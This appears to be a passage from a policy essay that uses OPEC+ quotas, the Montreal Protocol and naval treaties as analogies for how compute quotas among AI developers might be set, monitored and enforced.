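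On 29 November 2026, OPEC+ ministers adopted the assessment as the reference for 2027 baselines but allowed more talks with the consultants until the end of March. They postponed the quotas until June, as Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* explains. OPEC+ hasn't published the country results, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

War in the Gulf and in Ukraine has made production capacity harder to measure. In Gulf News' *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*, the analyst Jorge Leon points out that every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary. A developer whose chips sat idle during the base year for lack of electricity could make the same claim. An independent auditor can narrow such a dispute, but members still need to agree beforehand on what the auditor should measure and to accept the result.

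### Ozone: percentage cuts and later deadlines

The Montreal Protocol began with a proportional rule. Each industrialised country had to return to its 1986 level of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, then cut to 80% and later 50% of that level.

Countries could trade off one chemical against another within a group, based on how much ozone each destroys. For example, a tonne of one fire-fighting gas counts ten times as much as a tonne of the most common CFC. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents similarly gives more weight to a faster chip.

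In 1990 the members agreed to phase out these chemicals by 2000, which removed most of the problem of dividing them. When a cap falls to zero, the proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules all give everyone zero. Members could then argue only about how fast to reach zero and who should pay. With a compute cap above zero, shares would remain open to dispute for as long as the cap lasted.

Developing countries with low consumption per person got ten more years to comply. From 1990, richer countries also paid the agreed extra costs of switching for them through a Multilateral Fund. *The Montreal Protocol* (2005) puts contributions at about $2 billion between 1991 and 2005. That averages under $1 million per year for each of 142 developing countries, though large producers such as China received far more.

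Members report their production and trade every year. A committee of ten countries first examines apparent breaches, then all the members decide what to do. The treaty also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so that factories couldn't escape the limits by moving to a country that hadn't joined.

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that by 2011, members of the Montreal Protocol had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98%, and that most had met most of their targets well ahead of schedule. Developing countries had cut theirs by over 87%. Much of what remained was HCFCs, replacement chemicals that do less damage and have later deadlines.

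Compliance was imperfect. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and Russia and several other countries missed their deadlines. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Air samples had revealed emissions that national reports missed, and electricity records might similarly reveal undeclared chips.

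### What made the Montreal Protocol work?

Cheap substitutes probably mattered most. Industrialised countries received no money and no extra time, yet they cut quickly too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it had alternatives to sell. Many countries finished early, which also suggests that complying by then cost less than governments had feared.

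Substitutes don't explain why poorer countries joined when they did. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created. Zhao and Ortolano conclude in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that the fund played a key role in China's decisions to join and to comply. They also mention China's wish to look responsible and its environmental agency's interest in gaining powers. Later deadlines answered a complaint about fairness and also lowered costs, because countries that waited could adopt technology others had already developed.

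Trade restrictions mainly put pressure on countries outside the treaty. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that the first 46 members included all the major producers, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers. The International Science Council also credits the restrictions with bringing in more members. Developing countries had the money, the extra time and the trade threat all at once, so nobody can say how many would have joined with only one of them.

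Compute has no equally convenient substitute. Better algorithms can replace some of it, but they defeat the purpose of the cap if they make models more capable just as fast. The nearest equivalent to DuPont's new products may be what developers could earn by moving chips from capabilities R&D to serving customers.

### From states to companies

These three agreements are a poor sample because they cover different goods in different periods, and historians remember them for conspicuous success or failure. States also tend to sign limits they expect to be able to meet, so good compliance may show only that an agreement required little. The cases can show that an outcome is possible, such as rivals keeping to unequal quotas for years without inspectors, but not how much more a state would comply if its share were fairer, because no comparable state received the same quota by a fairer procedure.

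Quotas should be easier to enforce on companies under a national regulator than on states. Japan could leave its quota agreement by giving notice, and the UAE could leave by announcing it a few days ahead, but a developer can't withdraw from a national law. Nobody in OPEC has a regulator's powers over Saudi Arabia, either. However, a company can split, merge or move abroad to get a larger quota, which a state can't easily do.

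A voluntary accord among developers would look much more like OPEC. A compute agreement between the United States and China would too, but the two governments would also be judging each other's military intentions, as the naval powers did. The naval treaty was easier to monitor because battleships were few, huge and slow to build. Data centres are also large and slow to build, but a foreign observer who can count the buildings can't see what the chips inside are doing.
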